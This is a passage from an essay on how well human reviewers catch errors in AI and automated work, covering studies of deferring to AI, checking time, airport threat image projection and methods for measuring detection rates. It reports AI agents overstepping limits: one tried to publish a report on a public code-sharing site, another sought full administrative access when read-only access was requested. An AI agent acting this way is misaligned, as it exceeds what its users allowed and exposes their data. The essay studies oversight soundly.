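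Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors work through written cases, with some answering before they saw the AI's analysis and others after. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they answered first, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The gap between the two orders could be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the analysis first scored about nine points higher, which is less likely to be chance.

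The AI alone averaged 87%, so a doctor who deferred to it would usually have scored higher. When doctors who had answered first consulted the AI, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Judging first ought to help doctors catch the AI's mistakes, but the trial measured average scores and not how often they caught them.

The trial also found that a doctor's answer can influence the AI system's. When the system received the doctor's answer together with the case, its own list of diagnoses tended to match. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. A hospital that wants two separate opinions therefore has to collect both before sharing either.

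### Making each check quicker

Another approach is to make errors easier to find. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a sensible person should check a machine's draft. Suppose that a share q of drafts contain an error, and that finding one takes κ minutes on average. Fixing an error during the check costs R minutes, and an error that escapes costs c minutes later. After V minutes of checking, the chance of having missed an error that is there is e^(−V/κ). The costs that depend on V are then

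V + q × (c − R) × e^(−V/κ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best checking time,

V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Substituting this back into q × e^(−V/κ), the share of drafts whose error escapes, gives q†. So that share does not depend on how often the machine is wrong, as long as q is above q†. When q is below q†, checking isn't worth the time. The table uses Lijo's example values of 10 minutes for R and 600 for c.

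| | Drafts with an error | Average time to find an error | Best checking time | Drafts whose error escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 5 minutes | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| Better machine | 2% | 5 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| Easier checking | 5% | 2.5 minutes | 6.2 minutes | 0.42% |

The better machine saves time, but the reviewer responds by checking less, so as many errors get through as before. Easier checking saves time and halves the errors that get through. An employer could make checking easier by linking each figure in a report to its source, or by showing what a command would delete. This result assumes a reviewer who knows the machine's error rate and cares about harm that may fall on somebody else.

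*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance on automated answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A reviewer who must work through a long explanation line by line may not save any effort.

Lijo also tested the effect of misplaced trust, using an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked short business briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When it was told that the drafting system was ten times more reliable than it really was, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true error rate. People may react less sharply, but a company runs a similar risk if it gives its reviewers a vendor's inflated accuracy figure.

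### Reviewing plans instead of commands

If people read each request less carefully when there are more of them, an organization could ask them to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject plans 13 times as often as permission prompts, but that does not show that they catch more dangerous actions when reviewing plans. A fair comparison would hide the same danger in a plan for some people and in a single command for others.

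People also turn off constant prompts, which makes the prompts less useful than a single plan that people read. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks skipped.

Plans can also show choices that a finished result hides, such as the early choices of method through which the AI agent influenced the 50 analysts. *AI Watchdog* mentions research in which people were better able to verify and steer a data analysis when it was split into subgoals and assumptions they could edit.

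But some dangers arise only after the plan has been approved. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. A reviewer could sensibly have approved a plan to "upload the report" or "set up billing access". Catching these dangers requires checking individual actions, and an automated check caught both.

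### What automated checks miss

An automated check isn't affected by boredom, and in Anthropic's experiment it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Both percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged.

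Automated checks seem to have particular trouble noticing omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others, then had AI systems review the papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A careful reader might have asked about unreported measures, but no system did.

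The seven errors also show that the systems' misses overlapped. If the eleven systems compared had missed errors independently, all eleven would have missed the same error about once in 6,500 times, rather than seven times in 100. Running the same model three times found nothing new, whereas adding different systems helped a great deal, so an organization that wants several automated checks should choose ones that differ. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors generally also made more comments, so they may have done better partly because they flagged possible errors more readily. The models tested date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

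The AI models that Fox and colleagues tested on medical notes had the same weakness. A model can compare an added or altered fact with the transcript, but when a fact is missing, the note contains no sentence to check. Rewording the instructions and taking votes among several answers did not help much. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help. This replaces one vague question about what is missing with a specific question about each fact.

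Fox and colleagues tried this in two ways, and both missed most of the notes with omissions. A process with several separate steps caught 24.6% of them and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single long instruction caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods have a d′, a measure of how well they tell the two kinds of notes apart, of about 1.2, so the single instruction seems to catch more only because it flags notes more readily.

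Doctors do not seem to have particular trouble noticing omissions, so a person may add most to an automated check by looking for what is missing. A reviewer who rereads what the machine has read will probably notice many of the same things, but one who works from a list of what should be there, such as a backup before a deletion or an allergy record in a medical note, is doing a different task from the machine and may miss different problems.

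### Should a person and a machine share a case?

One way to arrange review is to show the reviewer the machine's opinion and let them combine it with their own. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments of this kind. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse when the AI was better and to do better when the people were.

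Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, examined why people are bad at combining their own judgment with an AI's. They had 227 radiologists estimate how likely patients were to have certain conditions, with or without the estimates of an AI system that was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own closer to them, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI rated a condition as very unlikely, and fell when the AI's estimate was uncertain. Combining both sets of estimates by formula would have been more accurate than using the AI's alone, so the radiologists did have information that the AI lacked.

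#### Counting the same evidence twice

One reason is that the radiologists treated the AI's estimate as if it were independent of what they had seen. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist who has looked at the X-ray thinks this patient is 60% likely to have it. The AI estimates 30%. Its estimate is probably based on the same shadow the radiologist saw. If it usually gives about 60% to X-rays that look this worrying, an estimate of 30% is a reason to worry less. But a radiologist who treats the estimate as separate evidence will compare it with the 10% base rate and worry more.

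The size of the mistake depends on how much weight the radiologist gives each source. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues found to fit best,

final odds = (own odds)^d × (AI's likelihood ratio)^b

where the likelihood ratio is the odds implied by the AI's estimate divided by the odds for patients in general. Here the radiologist's own odds are 1.5, and the likelihood ratio is (3/7) / (1/9), or about 3.9. Full weight on both (d and b equal to 1) would give odds of 5.8, or 85%. The radiologists' actual weights were about 0.88 for their own opinion and 0.26 for the AI's, which gives 67%. Giving the AI little weight limits the damage, but the radiologist has still moved up from 60% when they should have moved down. The researchers estimate that treating the sources as independent points people in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

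A reviewer who is told that a case "passed the automated check" could make the same mistake. If the check uses the same features as the reviewer, a pass adds little to the reviewer's own impression, but the reviewer may feel twice as sure.

#### Dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how radiologists actually used the AI's estimates, it would usually be best to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If it cost far more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without AI help. The AI's estimates also did not save the radiologists any time. The study judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five specialists because there is often no definitive test. Its AI system dates from 2019.

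The follow-up, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), tested several ways of dividing the work. About 2,000 people judged whether statements were true or false, with estimates from the AI model GPT-4o. In some conditions the AI decided the statements for which its confidence was fairly high, and people judged only the rest. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those that nobody read.

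| Who decides | What people see of the AI's estimate | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Nothing | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything | One of three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything | The exact estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides clear cases, people the rest | Only the average for the cases they get | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
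| AI decides clear cases, people the rest | The exact estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides everything | Not applicable | 73.3% | None |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI was the most accurate arrangement and took less than half as much of people's time as having them judge every case. Once the AI had taken the clear cases, showing people its estimates for the others made no measurable difference. People had mainly been too confident in their own information rather than too distrustful of the AI. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

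The advantage of including people may be temporary. When the researchers recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best division of work was negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

#### Rare and serious problems

In these experiments, about a third of the statements were false and every mistake counted the same, so neither experiment tested rare disasters. For a late-stage threat, one clear advantage of dividing the cases is that problems become less rare in the reviewer's queue. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions with 10 bad ones, suppose an automated check sends a person 80% of the bad decisions and 2% of the good ones. The person then sees about 208 decisions, 8 of them bad, so the share of bad decisions rises from 0.1% to almost 4%. At five minutes per decision, the review takes 17 hours instead of 833.

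The drawback is that nobody sees the other two bad decisions. When the machine is confidently wrong, it decides the cases in which a person was most needed, and even a skilled, rested reviewer can't help because those cases never reach them. An organization could also have people examine a random sample of the confident decisions, which can reveal a common fault in the machine but is a poor defense against a rare one. With two bad decisions among nearly 9,800, a sample of 500 would include at least one of them only about 10% of the time.

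### Losing the skill to review

If machines handle the routine cases, people get less practice for the hard ones, as Bainbridge warned. Some of the first direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Many doctors now use AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the centers introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

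That is a large drop for experienced doctors within a few months. But the study was not randomized, and the patients examined without AI after it became available may have differed from those examined before. Doctors who expect the screen to mark growths may also search less actively when it doesn't. The drop could then reflect a change of habit more than a loss of ability, and a habit might be easier to reverse.

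Learning with AI may have the opposite effect on beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors trained with AI did better in their later independent work than doctors trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the difference. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes the evidence on both learning and loss of skill as scarce.

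For review, the loss of unaided skill matters most when the AI fails or is unavailable. A hospital can accept some loss if the AI is always on and doctors find more adenomas with it than they did before. It can accept much less if doctors are also supposed to catch what the AI misses, because finding an unmarked growth takes the same skill as working without the AI. Regular procedures without AI would keep doctors in practice, as the ten minutes of manual control did for people in the flight simulator, but the patients in those procedures would lose whatever benefit the AI provides.

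## How to test what a review process catches

An organization that redesigns its review process needs to know whether reviewers now catch more problems. The figures it usually has already, such as how often reviewers approve, how long they take and how confident they feel, don't measure how many problems they catch.

### The limits of approval rates

A high approval rate is poor evidence that reviewers aren't reading what they approve. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests that many users click through without reading. They may well do so, but a perfect reviewer could approve even more. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer rejects only 0.1% of requests, while these users reject 3%.

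Suppose that a share p of requests is bad, and that the reviewer has a detection rate of H and a false alarm rate of F. The share of requests they approve is

A = 1 − pH − (1 − p)F

When bad requests are rare, the approval rate almost entirely measures how often reviewers refuse harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 is bad, catching every bad request instead of none lowers the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A reviewer who approves 97% of requests might catch every bad one and wrongly refuse 2.9% of the good ones, or catch none and wrongly refuse 3.0%.

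Approval rates are more useful when problems are common. If 5% of requests are bad, a reviewer who approves 99% of all requests has caught at most a fifth of the bad ones. This reasoning doesn't work for late-stage threats because they are too rare.

### Confidence, effort and detection

*Looks Fine to Me*, by Dinithi Dissanayake and colleagues, separates three kinds of oversight that people often treat as one. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. *Behavioral oversight* is what an observer can see them do, such as reading code or running tests. *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the problem.

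The researchers had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a silent defect, which passed the automated checks. In the last two, it had a visible failure, which made the checks fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem. Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their code, but the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

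Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). Their average confidence that the code met every requirement was 4.13 out of 5, and they rated it 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%). The paper doesn't report a detection rate for the visible failures, a false alarm rate for the correct code, or average confidence for either. The researchers report that people readily noticed the visible failures, which is unsurprising because nobody could hand in code that failed the checks.

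| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
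| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Detection varied ninefold between tasks, while confidence hardly changed. Time was also a misleading guide to detection. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of that difference is the time spent fixing it. Comparing times across tasks would also have misled a manager, because the class-times task took 8.7 minutes on average and produced one fix, while the charges task took 6.1 minutes and produced nine.

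People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding the defect might have made them feel thorough. The ratings were also useful only for comparing the same person's work on different tasks, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others.

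Counting extra checks was no better as a measure. People did some checking beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 cases, so an organization that counted any extra check as proper review would have reported a success rate of 92%. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in 35, and recognized the defect in 30. They fixed 26 of those 30 defects, and another two through less targeted checking. In the charges task, for instance, rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the missing refunds, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

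People also spent more of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect (62%) than on tasks where they missed it (43%), probably because they were reading or thinking. Software that treated a pause in typing as a sign of inattention would have flagged people more often when they were succeeding. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. The display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A company that measured only speed and confidence would have considered the display a success.

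Skill mattered more than any of these signs. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Threat image projection

The most direct way to measure detection is to plant known problems among real items. Airports have the longest experience with this, using a system called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a common version. The software holds a library of X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs. From time to time it merges one with the image of a real passenger's bag, choosing a position and angle and adjusting the color and brightness to suit whatever overlaps it. The screener inspects the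 bag as usual, and the system records a hit if they flag the planted item and a miss if they don't.

Screeners learn immediately whether they caught a planted item, which they rarely find out with real threats. The airport calculates each screener's hit rate, the share of planted items they detected. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work.

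The results can also improve the test. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses them to replace images that nearly everyone catches and to check whether images that many people miss are unrealistically hard. But *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that almost 14% of airports submitted no results in fiscal year 2013. TSA said this was partly because new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software, so it had switched the test images off.

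Before TSA used planted images, it relied mainly on covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a prohibited item through a checkpoint. According to *Airport Passenger Screening*, a review from 2003, the agency considered these tests only a "snapshot" of a screener's ability. Planted images can give far more results for each screener, but they test only how well screeners read X-rays, not how well they search bags or passengers.

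#### Do planted items predict real detection?

Screeners caught 88% of the threats that software had added to images at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate how realistic 600 of these images were. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, either because the item looked out of place in the image or because no terrorist would have put it there. In one, a gun lay on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat added to a bag.

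Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% hit rate probably overstates how well screeners would detect real threats. By a rough calculation, even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must still have caught about 82% of the rest to reach 88% overall. But even a realistic planted gun is of a familiar kind, and a real attacker might use something that is not in the library. Nobody can measure the error directly, because real bombs are rare and a missed one may never come to light.

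Planted items seem more reliable for comparing screeners. Screeners who catch more planted items also do better on a separate certification test. That test uses images too, so the agreement doesn't prove that either measure predicts performance against a real attacker. But it suggests that an airport can use the share of planted items caught to decide who needs more training, or whether a new shift pattern helps.

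Planted problems also affect the performance they are meant to measure. They make problems more common, which should weaken the prevalence effect, and feedback on them may keep reviewers interested. If an organization plants problems for a month and then stops, its reviewers may do worse afterwards than they did in the test.

An organization could use the same method with AI agents, but it must make sure a planted problem can't do damage if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic did this by changing only the text of the permission prompt. A company that planted a defect in real code would need to remove it automatically after the review.

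### How many test items are enough?

Suppose a reviewer catches every planted problem. If their true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten straight catches, m is about 26%, so the reviewer could still be missing a quarter of all problems. A claim of 95% detection requires m to be below 5%, which takes 59 straight catches. The table shows how many test items other claims require, and how the number grows if the reviewer misses one.

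| Detection rate claimed | Items needed with no misses | Items needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Good reviewers will often fail a test that requires them to catch 59 problems in a row. Someone who catches 97.5% of problems has only about a 22% chance of passing, so one miss doesn't show that their detection rate is below 95%.

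The test can also take a long time. If a reviewer sees 60 cases a day and one in 50 is planted, it takes about 49 working days to see 59 planted cases. If only one in 200 is planted, it takes about 197 days. Ten reviewers could see the same number in a tenth of the time, but their combined result might hide one reviewer who misses many of them.

When reviewers miss many items, a simple formula gives a 95% interval for the detection rate. If they catch a share h of n items, the interval is approximately

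h ± 1.96 × √[h(1 − h) / n]

Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, with a margin of error from about 11.5% to 15.7%. That range accounts only for chance, not for differences between the experiment and real use.

The variety of test items can matter more than the number. The same formula gives an interval of 28% to 51% for the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, if every case counts as independent. But there were only six different defects, and some were much harder to catch than others. Treating those six as a sample of all the defects an agent might produce widens the interval to roughly 15% to 64%. Testing a thousand more people on the same six defects would hardly narrow it. Likewise, 59 straight catches of one obvious command show only that the reviewer can recognize that command.

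### Choosing the test items

An organization should plant test items throughout a session, at random positions that it records. Otherwise the test may measure only how reviewers perform when they are fresh. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research center, describes a study that planted test images at working checkpoints. When the workload was high, the hit rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes, then fell faster as the shift went on. The researchers could see this only because test images kept appearing during the shift.

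The planted problems should also be as hard to catch as the ones that reach the reviewer. To test the last check, an organization should run its planted problems through the earlier checks and use only those that pass. In Anthropic's experiment, this would have lowered the testers' detection rate from 13.6% to about 5%.

A test needs separate results for each kind of problem, because an average could hide a weakness in the kind that does the most harm. A reviewer might be good at spotting destructive commands but poor at noticing that an agent is about to send private data to the wrong place or has left out a backup.

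The test also has to count false alarms. Airports typically summarize planted-image results as a hit rate alone, which a screener can raise by flagging more bags. Measuring false alarms requires no planting, since harmless items are plentiful, but someone still has to confirm that the items used are harmless. If a reviewer wrongly flags 30 of 1,000 harmless items, the 95% interval for their false alarm rate is about 2% to 4%.

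*Looks Fine to Me* gives no false alarm rates, which also makes one of its results hard to interpret. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks, and 51% after the researchers showed them how their solutions had done. They did extra checks about as often as before but aimed them better, which suggests that they had become better at finding defects. They may also have become more suspicious of everything. Without knowing how often they objected to correct code, we can't tell how much each change contributed to the improvement.

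A test should continue after the reviewer notices the problem. Participants failed to fix a silent defect in four of the 30 cases where they recognized it through targeted checks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, recommends measuring how well people intervene and whether the system recovers, along with detection, time and mental workload.

### When reviewers recognize the test

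TSA has its local staff run covert tests, and in fiscal year 2015 it hired a contractor to run the same tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests than on the local ones. TSA already suspected that the local tests were not staying secret, since some airports scored much higher than others on identical tests. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was difficult to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognize.

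The gap shrank after TSA discussed the results with the airports. By 2019, TSA had taken further steps to improve its covert tests, according to GAO. But outside testers can be more lenient than internal ones. Pass rates on the annual certification exam dipped in 2010, when TSA staff took over the scoring from a contractor and allowed less flexibility.

Screeners can also recognize some planted X-ray images because the images look artificial. A screener could then score well by learning to spot bad image editing, which wouldn't help them find a real bomb. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also had a clue that they were being tested. One said that failing a task in the first round "made me think there might be a trap", and checked more thoroughly in the second.

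Researchers can hide from participants what an experiment measures, as Anthropic did. An organization testing its own reviewers could tell them that it plants test items but not when, as airports do. Secret testing might give a more natural result the first time, but staff would probably find out from the feedback or from one another.

Laboratory tests can overestimate or underestimate how much reviewers catch at work. In the mammogram study, radiologists missed far fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic, so a hospital that relied on the laboratory figure would have been too optimistic. But a participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks felt low stakes and didn't seem worth as much effort, so that person might do better at work. That study also used short functions, whereas a real defect may be in a large program that the reviewer either knows well or has never seen.

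Planting items in real work gives a better estimate of how many problems people miss there than a laboratory experiment does. The laboratory is better for finding out why they miss them, because researchers can control the order, difficulty and frequency of the items.

### Does any law require a measured detection rate?

The European Union's aviation security rules (2023) require an evaluation of each X-ray screener's performance every six months. Screeners must also renew their certification at least every three years, which involves an image test and an evaluation of their performance on the job. An airport that uses planted images for regular training needs a library of at least 6,000 images showing at least 1,500 different threats, so that screeners can't memorize them. The sections on certification and training don't set a minimum detection rate, although many airports apply one.

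US law requires TSA to test screeners during operations, and anyone who fails must retrain before doing the tested task again. TSA also sets a monthly target for planted images but keeps it secret. The secrecy is understandable because an attacker could use the number, but it means passengers can't judge how good the screening is.

A test of a review process needs to cover both the equipment and the people who use it. TSA once assessed its body scanners without measuring how well operators handled the alarms. GAO recommended measuring the technology and the staff together, and the Department of Homeland Security agreed. A hospital has the same gap if it knows how accurate its diagnostic software is but not how often doctors correct the software's mistakes.

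Rules for AI generally don't require anyone to measure how many problems reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks describe what human overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. Article 14 of the AI Act is an example, though the technical standards that will support it could still require a measured detection rate.

The EDPS goes further in its non-binding guidance. It recommends regular external audits of human oversight and suggests using simulated anomalies to check whether reviewers are paying attention, with threat image projection as its example. It also describes a proposal for organizations to publish the results of tests of their human oversight. Publishing a detection rate would be much less risky for a welfare office that checks for wrongful debt notices than for an airport, which has good reason to keep its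 rate secret.
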